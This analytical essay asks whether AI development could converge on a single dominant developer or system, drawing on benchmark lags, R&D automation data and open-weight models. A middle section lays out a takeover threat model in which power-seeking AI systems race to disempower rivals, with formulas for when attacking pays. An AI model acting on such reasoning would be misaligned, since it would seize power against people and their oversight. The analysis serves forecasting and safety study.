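Suppose a follower releases a model that matches one the leader released three months earlier. If the leader had kept its model internal for six months and the follower had kept its own for one, the true lag is eight months. If both had waited six months, the true lag would be three months, the same as the gap between releases. A leader could therefore hide a growing lead by keeping its models internal for longer.

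Developers know more than outsiders about how far ahead the leading model is. Anthropic has adapted Epoch AI's method into an internal index that covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Its scores are not comparable with the public scores, so publishing them would not settle which model leads.

Strong models can have visible effects even while unreleased. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Outsiders can infer from such a jump that somebody has a new capability, but not how far behind the other developers are.

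Saturated benchmarks also hide leads. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (a set of advanced mathematics problems), 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Even a far better model could beat these scores by at most two percentage points. As scores approach the maximum on more tests, the top developers will look increasingly level even if one is ahead.

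Test settings can make a lead look larger than it is. According to R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, the model needed a custom adapter to get a near-perfect result. The adapter added about 37 percentage points, so an equally capable rival tested without one would appear far behind. Comparisons are reliable only when one evaluator tests every model under the same conditions. Epoch AI reduces the problem by running its own tests and collecting independent results, but it also uses developer-reported scores.

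The measured gap also depends on the index. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53. Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63, so a customer with a fixed budget could run more than twice as many tasks on Astra. Neither index's capability score accounts for this difference in cost.

### Leads in a single field

A general score can also hide a large lead in one field. Epoch AI calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber capabilities, and a model can score 160 in mathematics but 155 overall. The cyber index includes many tests that the general one leaves out, so a breakthrough in hacking might barely change the general ranking.

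Astra may be an example of this. OpenAI says the model meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own safety framework and scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for OpenAI's previous best cyber model. This is a big advance over OpenAI's earlier work, but it does not show how large the gap is between OpenAI and Anthropic or Google.

In October 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities, noticeably more than their average lag on the general index. A cyber lead deserves separate attention because a developer could use it directly against its rivals, whereas a lead in mathematics would help it only indirectly.

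### What a runaway leader would look like

The evidence would favour convergence if one developer held first place in every major field for many months while every follower's lag grew. Each condition rules out a more ordinary explanation. A developer could stay first on the general index for a long time because of a good release schedule, or dominate one field because it specialises. A growing score gap could come from faster progress across the whole industry.

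OpenAI comes closest on the first part. It led for most of 2024, 2025 and early 2026, and its longest lead after GPT-4 lasted seven months. But Anthropic then led for about three months, and when OpenAI retook the lead, it was ahead by only 2 points, or less than two months of progress at the recent trend. OpenAI claims that Astra leads in fields including computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity and science, but Astra only tied with Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's separate index for coding agents.

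The followers' lags fit convergence toward one agent least well. The runner-up was almost level with the leader in September 2026, and the best Chinese model trailed by slightly less than in January. If one developer were already growing faster than the others, at least the Chinese lag should have lengthened by now.

This record counts more heavily against a slow breakaway than against a sudden one, because a sudden one could also follow a close race. Suppose a forecaster thinks the record had a 70% chance of occurring if a single winner is coming and a 90% chance if the balance is stable. The likelihood ratio is then 0.78, which lowers a 25% probability of convergence only to 21%.

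## How large a lead would let one system win outright?

The lead a system needs to gain a decisive strategic advantage depends on how fast it can act. A month might be plenty for a system that could disable its rivals in a week, so a sudden breakaway could start from a small lead. Even a year might be too little for a system that needed two years to disable its rivals.

### A race between attack and defence

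Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a simple model of this problem, the Lag-Attack-Defense model. It describes two AI systems that pursue their own goals and seek power. The first has a reason to disable the second before it becomes a threat, so the second has a reason to prepare. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence in place, whatever form the action takes. The model has four durations:

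- Takeoff time (*TT*) runs from a system's creation until it acts autonomously and can plan an attack or a defence. It is the same for both systems.
- Lag time (*LT*) is how much later the second system's takeoff begins.
- Attack time (*AT*) is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (*DT*) is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and complete a defence.

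Counting from the start of the first system's takeoff, its earliest possible attack comes at *TT* + *AT*. The second system's earliest possible defence comes at *LT* + *TT* + *DT*. The outcome is unipolar exactly when the attack comes first:

*TT* + *AT* < *LT* + *TT* + *DT*

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels:

*AT* < *LT* + *DT*

A ten-year takeoff and a ten-day takeoff therefore lead to the same outcome if the other three times are the same. In practice those times would probably differ, because whatever sped up takeoff would probably speed up attack and defence too.

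The condition favours the leader, because a follower that can defend as fast as the leader can attack still loses because it starts later. If defence takes longer than attack, the leader wins however small its lead. It also wins if the lag is longer than the attack time, because the follower is still in takeoff when the attack ends. Someone who expects a lag of months, but attack and defence times of days, should therefore be confident that one system would win. In one such example, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein get a probability of at least 92%.

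They argue provisionally that defence is slower than attack and that the lag is long. On defence, they cite computer security research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, though defenders may gain it as investment grows. The case for a long lag looks weaker in late 2026, when the top two developers have almost equal scores. However, published lags are only a rough substitute for *LT*, because no developer has begun a takeoff in this sense.

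The model can also use probabilities. Suppose attack time averages 120 days with a standard deviation of 40, defence time 45 days with a standard deviation of 15, and lag 60 days with a standard deviation of 20. These inputs are illustrative. If the three times are independent and normally distributed, *LT* + *DT* − *AT* is also normal. Its mean is 60 + 45 − 120 = −15 days, and its standard deviation is the square root of 20² + 15² + 40², or about 47 days. A value above zero means a unipolar outcome, and the chance of this is about 38%. The table shows how the result changes with the inputs, with the standard deviations of attack and defence times scaled in proportion to their means.

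| Change to the example | Attack, days | Defence, days | Lag, days | Chance of a unipolar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 45 | 60 | 38% |
| Lag twice as long | 120 | 45 | 120 | 83% |
| Attack and defence twice as fast | 60 | 22.5 | 60 | 78% |
| Attack and defence take 50% longer | 180 | 67.5 | 60 | 22% |

Doubling the speed of attack and defence has almost as large an effect as doubling the lag. A 60-day lead could therefore be harmless for years and then become decisive because AI systems act faster, even if no published measure of the lag changes.

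Uncertainty about attack time accounts for 72% of the variance in the original example. If analysts knew the lag was exactly 60 days, the answer would move only from 38% to 36%. The lag is the easiest of the three times to measure, but measuring it more precisely would hardly help without a better idea of how long an attack takes.

### Dropping the assumptions

This result rests on eight assumptions. There are only two systems, they meet only once, and both know which is ahead. Their roles are fixed, with the leader as attacker and the follower as defender, and both act as soon as they can. Each decides without knowing what the other has chosen. A defence works if and only if it is finished. The two systems cannot avoid conflict by bargaining.

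Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein first drop the assumption that both systems act automatically. A leader that can choose will compare the value of winning (*V*), of attacking and failing (*F*), and of not attacking (*N*). It attacks if its chance of success is greater than

(*N* − *F*) / (*V* − *F*)

If winning is worth 100, failing 0 and not attacking 20 (all invented values), the leading system attacks when its chance of winning is above 20%. If failure would bring heavy retaliation, worth −100, the threshold rises to 60%, and a leader with a 38% chance would hold back. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the value of winning to be so high that leaders would almost always attack, and followers almost always defend, unless failure carried a heavy penalty.

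Letting the systems choose their roles makes little difference. A follower could attack too, but it would succeed only if *LT* + *AT* were less than *DT*, and it would have no defence if the leader attacked first.

Uncertainty about who is ahead matters more. A system that might be the follower has a lower chance of winning and a higher chance of being attacked, so defence becomes more attractive. Having more rivals also makes defence more attractive, because the leader has to beat all of them to win outright. If it had an 83% chance of beating each of four rivals, and the results were independent, it would beat all four only 47% of the time. Having to divide its resources would lower that figure, while weaknesses shared by all four rivals would raise it.

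Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein keep the assumption that bargaining fails. They rely on the political scientist James Fearon, who explained that states may fight costly wars a deal could have avoided because they misrepresent their strength or can't trust each other to keep the deal. If a follower made concessions, the leader would be just as able to attack later, and possibly stronger. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that large gains from trade could give the leader a reason to keep its word, which would favour a multipolar outcome. The assumption that bargaining fails is also hard to defend while human owners, courts and governments can punish an AI system's operator for breaking an agreement.

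In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, every defence is either perfect or useless, so only the order of attack and defence matters, not the difference in capability. This conflicts with Bostrom's view that the shape of takeoff matters. In his example, a project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. Its AI takes nine months to get from human level to the "crossover point", where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore becomes superintelligent in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover point, and Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

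The disagreement disappears if a stronger side is merely more likely to win. One formula that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take from the economics of conflict gives the leader's chance of success as

*C*₁^*m* / (*C*₁^*m* + *C*₂^*m*)

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the compute that the leader and the follower devote to the conflict, and *m* measures how much superiority counts. If *m* is 1, the leader needs 19 times its rival's compute for a 95% chance of winning. If *m* is 4, it needs only about 2.1 times as much. Nobody knows what *m* would be for a conflict between AI systems, so even a precise measurement of the leader's superiority would not show whether it was decisive.

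### How much improvement fits into a lead

Recursive self-improvement could turn a short lead into a large difference in capability, but only if the leader's capability doubles in much less time than the length of the lead. If both systems follow the same path, the number of doublings between them is the lead divided by the doubling time. The table uses 30-day months.

| Time for capability to double | One-month lead | Four-month lead |
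|---|---|---|
| One week | 4.3 doublings, 20 times as capable | 17 doublings, over 100,000 times |
| Two weeks | 2.1 doublings, 4.4 times | 8.6 doublings, 380 times |
| One month | 1 doubling, 2 times | 4 doublings, 16 times |
| Four months | 0.25 doublings, 1.2 times | 1 doubling, 2 times |
| One year | 0.08 doublings, 1.06 times | 0.33 doublings, 1.3 times |

Capability has no natural unit, so a doubling could mean many things. One common measure is the length of task that a model can complete. The recent trend of about 15 ECI points a year implies that this length doubles roughly every four months. A system with a four-month lead could then handle tasks twice as long as its rival can, but that would not obviously enable it to disable the rival.

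Self-improvement may not be much faster, because returns to research seem to be diminishing. Developers have had to multiply the resources they put into training for each equal reduction in a model's prediction errors. Algorithms have improved at a fairly steady rate while the field grew rapidly, which suggests that each advance takes more work than the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the same pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required an ever larger research effort.

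If training a successor model takes three to six months, a one-month lead ends before the leader can finish one, and a four-month lead allows one at most. Chips, power stations and data centres take months or years to build, and an AI system that designs better algorithms can't speed up construction much.

These obstacles are less serious if AI systems can improve without a new training run. They might learn new skills as they work, as people do, or rewrite the software around the model in days. How far such improvements could go is very uncertain, and current AI research is a poor guide because it is built around retraining.

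The leader would also have to turn its capability into power before the follower caught up. This links the doubling condition to the Lag-Attack-Defense model, which treats attack and defence times as fixed. But a leader that improves quickly can shorten its attack time during the race, so a lag that was too short at the start may be long enough by the end.

### When a lead compounds

Whether the leader's advantage grows depends on how strongly AI progress feeds back into further progress. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep speeding up without any growth in human labour or compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, developers improve algorithmic efficiency by reducing the compute an AI system needs to reach a given capability. Acceleration sustains itself if a 1% gain in efficiency raises the speed of further gains by more than 1%.

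Their model has no rivals in it, but applying the same idea directly to capability shows what the threshold would mean for a race. Suppose a follower repeats everything the leader did, exactly four months later:

- Below the threshold, the advantage fades. If capability grows with the square of time, the leader is nine times as capable when the follower has been going for two months, but only 1.4 times as capable when it has been going for twenty.
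- At the threshold, growth is exponential and the ratio between them never changes.
- Above the threshold, the ratio rises faster and faster. On one such path, a leader that starts out 1.3 times as capable is five times as capable eleven months later.

The lag is four months in all three cases, so analysts who track it also need to know whether progress itself is speeding up.

Even above the threshold, the acceleration may not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which happen when AI improves only some of the algorithms used in training. If two necessary processes each use half of the compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one, the total only falls by about half. Further progress then depends on the other process. AI might also become very good at easily checked work, such as coding and mathematics, without improving as quickly at messier tasks. A leader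 with such an AI could have far better algorithms than a rival and still lack the broad abilities needed to overpower it.

### What developers report about automation

The most direct evidence of feedback is how much AI research AI systems already do, and most of the figures come from the developers themselves. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates the company's AI research and development on a six-step scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude models "led" 26% of that work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous on none of it. Anthropic derived these ratings from internal records, including Slack messages.

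If Claude finished its 26% share of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The tasks that AI hasn't taken over soon limit the overall pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Collaboration on other tasks could also speed up research, so the total speedup could exceed 1.35 times.

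OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Those measurements and Anthropic's index track different things, so comparing them cannot show which company has automated more.

Public tests are easier to check but less relevant. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to near-perfect scores fifteen months later on CORE-Bench, a test of whether models can reproduce published research from the original code and data. Reproducing a result is much easier than deciding what to study next. Cunningham and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the models of 2025.

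Staff estimates of their own productivity are probably the least reliable evidence. Anthropic's engineers reported being about four times as productive with Claude, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. METR, which tests AI models, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times in its survey of technical workers. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, METR cites earlier research on the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also criticises Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated.

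### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues combined the available figures into a rough test. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the effect of efficiency on capability, measured in ECI points, at about 6.5. The remaining quantity must then exceed 1/6.5, or 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

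They compared this threshold with Anthropic's survey. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. If engineers really became four times as productive over those 16 points, the gain was about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points. METR's survey figures would give only 2% to 4% per point.

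Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is getting stronger but is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. OpenAI, for instance, reported that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months. The conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. Estimates of yearly progress in algorithms range from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold. With the other inputs unchanged, an estimate of 2.5-fold for frontier-scale models would raise the threshold to about 18% per point. An estimate of tenfold would lower it to about 7%, below the 9% implied by Anthropic's survey.

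Two weeks after that analysis, 22 researchers published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and, in a personal capacity, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that fully automating AI R&D could compress years of AI progress into months or less. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, but copies of a capable enough AI could add the equivalent of millions more.

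In *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, 董 reports on a paper that estimates the return to research at about 1.2 to 1.9, based on historical data from three areas of AI research. If AI research were fully automated and returns stayed in that range, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

This forecast is consistent with the finding that feedback is currently too weak, because it describes what could happen after full automation, while Cunningham and colleagues measured the effect of partial automation. But using a return of 1.9 in their test would lower the threshold to about 8% per point, so the two analyses disagree about how close the threshold is.

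InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports the 22 researchers' warning that, under these conditions, a small lead could grow into a decisive advantage for a company or a state. The researchers also say that limited hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent the intelligence explosion. The warning follows from the arithmetic if the speed forecast is right. Suppose progress speeds up by a constant percentage each month until it is ten times as fast after 18 months, and a follower takes the same path four months later. At the 18-month mark, the follower would be behind by 31 months of progress at today's pace.

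### What would change this assessment

The evidence does not show that leads are compounding yet. Anthropic reported a steep rise in automation between February and August 2026, but OpenAI retook first place on the ECI in September. This is weak evidence against compounding, because it is only one change of leader and OpenAI may have automated just as much.

The assessment would change if the developer with the most automated research increased its lead, measured in months, over several generations of models. For example, it might be two months ahead of its nearest rival with one generation, four with the next and seven with the one after. A lucky release date could explain one increase, but probably not two in a row. The evidence would be stronger if the leader's share of compute had not risen, because buying more chips could also explain a growing lead.

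Analysts cannot run this test yet because they don't know which developer has automated the most. InfoCom reports that the 22 researchers want governments to require developers to disclose how much of their research is automated and how fast their systems are improving. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give embedded outside evaluators access to data and systems comparable to what its employees have. If the evaluators applied the same scale to several companies, including their unreleased models, they could see whether automation came before a growing lead or at the same time.

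## Do open-weight models keep the field plural?

Even if one developer's lead compounds until no other closed developer can keep up, anyone might still be able to download a model only months behind its best. Open-weight models therefore seem to protect against convergence on one agent. How much they protect depends on how far they trail the leading models and on whether anyone keeps paying to train new ones.

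### What release changes

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, copy it and train it further. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the consequences in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Users can keep their data on private machines and build on a model that no provider can alter or retire. However, the developer can no longer monitor use, ban users or repair safeguards, and users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The developer also can't withdraw the model, because it has no access to private copies.

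A capability released as open weights is harder to lose than a share of compute or revenue. If Moonshot went bankrupt or a rival bought it, other people could still run its Kimi K3 model on their own chips.

Users who have a model's weights still need compute, money and data to build the next model, and developers rarely publish the data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Users can adapt the model they have, but they mostly have to wait for its developer to release a much better one.

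### How far behind open models are

Estimates of the lag range from about three to ten months. Epoch AI compares models on its general capability index, the ECI, and reports several narrower tests in *Open-weight models*. AISI runs its own hacking tests. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, fitted a curve to METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The last two rows of the table pool results from 17 benchmarks, eight of which are private (their questions are not publicly available).

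| Measure | Period | Lag, months |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 |
| General index, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Length of task, Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Cyber tasks and simulated attacks, AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 |
| Cyber index, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 |
| Furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | about 7 |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 |
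| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 |

The gap between open-weight models and the frontier averages 8 points in 2026. At its recent pace, the frontier would take almost seven months to gain that much, but Epoch AI reports a lag of four months.

Most of the difference comes from a generous definition of catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it resampled the benchmark results many times and re-estimated every score each time. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up with an earlier leader if the open model beat that leader in at least 5% of the resamples, even if the open model was probably weaker.

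Suppose three leading models came out seven, four and one months ago, with scores of 150, 153 and 158, and an open model scores 151 today (the numbers are invented). The open model beats the first but not the second, so a strict count puts it four months behind. If it beats the second in 10% of resamples, Epoch AI's rule puts it only one month behind, counting from the third model's release. It is 7 points behind either way, because the rule doesn't apply to the gap in points.

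At 14 points a year, four months of progress equals 4.7 points, so the rule in effect leaves out the other 3.3. Epoch AI gets a lag of six months with a strict rule. The remaining difference of a few weeks probably arises because the frontier advances in jumps. In the example, the leader was 2 points above the open model's level on the day it passed that level.

Six months is the better figure for judging when open models can replace the leader's. The rise from 3.5 months to four is not evidence that open models are slipping, because the earlier estimate averaged over score levels instead of days and had a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag also varied widely within the period that estimate covered. In the summer of 2024, Epoch AI rated Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

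### Why private tests show a longer lag

Open-weight developers may tune their models to public tests more than closed developers do, and the comparison of 17 benchmarks supports this suspicion. It measures how long after a closed model first passes a score threshold an open model passes the same one, with thresholds usually set five percentage points apart. Across about 110 pairs of closed and open models matched this way, the lag is nearly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones.

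The finding has several weaknesses. Some of the private benchmarks are only partly private, and many older scores come from the developers themselves. Few benchmarks cover every important model, so Claude Opus 4.7 judged which thresholds to count, and people overruled it in some cases. Testers tend to run Chinese models on third-party servers to protect their questions, and a faulty setup would make the models look worse than they are. On the other hand, and more speculatively, closed developers probably learn more from paying customers, so the lag on everyday work could be even longer than on private tests.

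In hacking, open-weight models' lag behind closed ones is the time defenders have to prepare. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. During most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

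This narrowing may not have lasted. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has seen. AISI warned that its result was not a prediction of whether open models would make similar jumps. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

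### Is the lag shrinking?

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that open models' lag behind closed ones moves in cycles. A closed developer starts a new era, as OpenAI did with reasoning models in 2024, and then others work out how to copy the advance. In their tests, open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the first reliable agent. They conclude that the time needed to catch up halves with each era.

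That conclusion depends partly on the choice of Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 scored higher in the same tests, and open models took six months to match it. The leading closed developers also release newer models while open models catch up to the one that opened an era. They released a model every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agent era. Open models went from about two releases behind to almost three, although each release may now be a smaller step.

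Mozilla's data look even more favourable to open models. The length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would take the lead in about 11 months. This forecast is probably unreliable, because such a reversal would be remarkable and the curve is fitted to only a few models.

On the 17 benchmarks, by contrast, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Because the measures disagree so much, the safest reading is that open models trail by four to ten months and that the trend is unknown. The lack of a clear trend is mild evidence for a stable balance, because if a leader were already pulling further ahead, the lag should have clearly grown on most measures.

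### Who uses open models

Even a very good open model does little to spread capability if few people run it. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a research dataset, measures use mainly by how often people download each model from Hugging Face and which models developers use as a base for their own. It also finds signs that US-based models remain relatively popular long after release.

Download counts are weak evidence about the frontier because most downloads are of tiny models. Chinese models had 41% of Hugging Face's downloads in the spring of 2026, more than American ones, as 龙 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. But where the size is known, models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date and those with over 100 billion for only 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Kimi K2, for comparison, has about a trillion. Downloads are also highly concentrated, with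 1.5% of the site's model repositories receiving 99.2% of them.

Counts of derived models show that developers depend on a few model families. The think tank Rockbridge Network Korea studied 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Global Times' *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* reports that 46.8% were built on Alibaba's Qwen, 14.7% on Google's Gemma, 13.8% on Meta's Llama and 9.3% on LG's EXAONE. Treating these as market shares gives an HHI of about 2,700, equivalent to fewer than four families of equal size. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the story, but the figures come from the Korean study.

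Developers' own totals need more caution. Alibaba said in August that others had made more than 300,000 models from Qwen. In late November, Hugging Face counted just over 170,000, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). Alibaba may have also counted models on other sites.

The share of tokens served is closer to actual use, but it is hard to measure across the whole market. In one week of October 2026, OpenRouter processed 172 trillion tokens, half of them with Chinese models and 11% with American ones, according to Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. The rest had no stated nationality. By early December, a different tracker showed a split of 73% Chinese and 19% American. Neither set of figures separates open models from closed ones, and OpenRouter is a small part of the market. Fireworks, a company that hosts open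 models, processed over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, or over 280 trillion a week, as Cloutier and colleagues report.

Consumer data show almost the opposite. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that American models had 81% of app downloads in the third quarter of 2026, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. The two results are compatible if programmers choose cheap models for bulk work while consumers use ChatGPT and its rivals.

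There is no comparably good figure for the share of firms that use open models. 龙 reports that half of the Fortune 500 deploy models through Hugging Face, but this includes their own private models. On Vercel, a platform for building web applications, open models handled almost a third of AI requests in June 2026, though a few heavy users could account for many of those requests.

### Developers can stop releasing

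If developers stopped publishing weights, existing copies would survive but would soon be out of date. Open models start 8 points behind the frontier, which gains 14 points a year, so after two years without a new release they would be 36 points behind, one and a half times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Users could narrow the gap by improving their models, but probably not by much without a lot of compute.

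A company's policy on releasing model weights can change quickly. Meta published the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025 but withheld those of its next flagship, Muse Spark, a year later. Epoch AI scored Muse Spark 3.5 points above Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a leading open model from the same month. Releasing Muse Spark's weights could have advanced open models by up to three months. In August 2026, Hindustan Times reported that Meta had released another model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights.

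Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released in November 2026, is also closed (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Epoch AI's data list the Max models from January 2025 onward as closed, so Qwen4-Max continues an existing practice. Alibaba sells access to its largest models and gives away many of the others. All 17 Chinese models that RedMonk's *Open and Closed* surveyed in May 2026 were open, so the survey evidently left out the Max series.

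Developers had not generally retreated from openness by late 2026. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and France's Mistral published those of Large 4, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. The warning sign would be several developers closing the models that currently define the open frontier, rather than withholding models they never released.

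### Who pays for the next one

Any hosting company can sell access to an open-weight model without having paid to train it, and competition between hosts pushes the price down toward the cost of running the model. Users benefit, but the developer can recover little of its training cost.

Suppose customers would spend $1 billion a year on a closed model, and its developer would have 60% of that, or $600 million, left for training after running costs. An open model that does the same work at a tenth of the price would reduce total spending to $100 million. If its developer serves 30% of that demand and keeps 20% of the revenue, it has $6 million for training, a hundredth as much. These figures are invented, but real price differences can be this large. According to 凤凰网科技, output from Z.ai's GLM-5.2 costs $4.40 per million tokens, while output from Claude Fable 5 costs $50.

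Market data suggest that open-weight developers earn less per token than closed ones and cannot count on revenue growing as fast as usage. The Red Line, a newsletter, estimates that closed models had 80% of token usage and 95% of revenue in 2025, which means they earned nearly five times as much per token as open models. UA.News reports that paid usage on OpenRouter rose 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026, while spending rose only 7.6-fold. The OpenRouter figures include closed models, so they show falling prices in general.

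Some companies can afford to give models away because they earn money from something else. Alibaba and Amazon sell cloud services, and Amazon released its first open-weight model in late 2026. Nvidia and AMD sell chips, and each published more than 200 model repositories in the first seven months of the year, more than anyone else. According to 华尔街见闻, many of these were existing models adapted to the companies' own hardware, and most of the American open models with over 100 billion parameters were adaptations of Chinese ones.

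Nvidia has a lasting reason to fund open models, since it profits when many firms buy chips to run them. But if the field relied on Nvidia for open models, it would depend on a company that already designs most of the world's AI computing capacity and that, as The Next Web reported in September 2026, is buying Hugging Face. Moonshot and Z.ai have no chip business to support their open models, so a failed funding round at either would deserve more attention than a fall in downloads.

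### Limits on copying

Distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, helps developers who are behind catch up cheaply. Closed developers can make it harder by blocking suspicious accounts, hiding a model's reasoning or restricting who may use their best systems. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified. This leaves most rivals with no outputs from it to train on.

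If open developers rely heavily on distillation, their lag should be longest in fields where closed models refuse to answer or are hard to buy. The longer lag in cyber fits this pattern, and The Decoder names distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness there. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances in hacking, which would have lengthened the lag even without distillation. A better test would be whether the lag grows in an ordinary field, such as mathematics, after closed developers restrict access.

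Governments could also end open release. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Pressure for one could return, because open models are becoming useful to attackers. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. An attack that caused serious damage might lead states to restrict advanced AI to a few license holders.

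### Do open weights guarantee a multipolar outcome?

Open weights make it hard for anyone to monopolise an ability for long. A closed developer can charge a high price for what only its newest model can do, but within a year or so customers can usually get the same from a cheaper open model. 龙 reports that many companies already send simple tasks to cheap models and reserve the expensive ones for difficult work. This limits how much a leader can earn from old advances and spend on more compute, but it leaves the leader's income from new advances largely intact.

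Open-weight models do much less against a decisive lead. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model's example with a 120-day attack and a 45-day defence, the leader had a 38% chance of winning when its rival was 60 days behind. If its only rivals relied on open models and were 180 days behind, its chance would be about 99%. A second developer close behind the first protects the balance in that model, and in late 2026 the closest rivals were other closed developers.

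Compute matters even when everyone has the same model, because a developer with ten times as many chips as its rival can run ten times as many copies. The leader can also download every open model and use whatever is new in it, while open developers have to guess at the leader's methods.

Open developers have nevertheless done surprisingly well with little compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute used for GPT-5 and about an eighty-sixth of that used for xAI's Grok 4, though its figures for the two closed models are speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out six and a half months after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher. This is good evidence that following takes much less compute than leading, but not that open developers could take the lead, or keep pace without a leader to learn from.

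The number of users is also a poor guide to the number of independent rivals. A leader with an 83% chance of beating each of four rivals has a 47% chance of beating them all if the results are independent. If all four rivals ran versions of Qwen and shared one exploitable flaw, the leader's chance of beating them all could be close to 83%. In that case, thousands of companies using the same model family would add little protection against a single winner.

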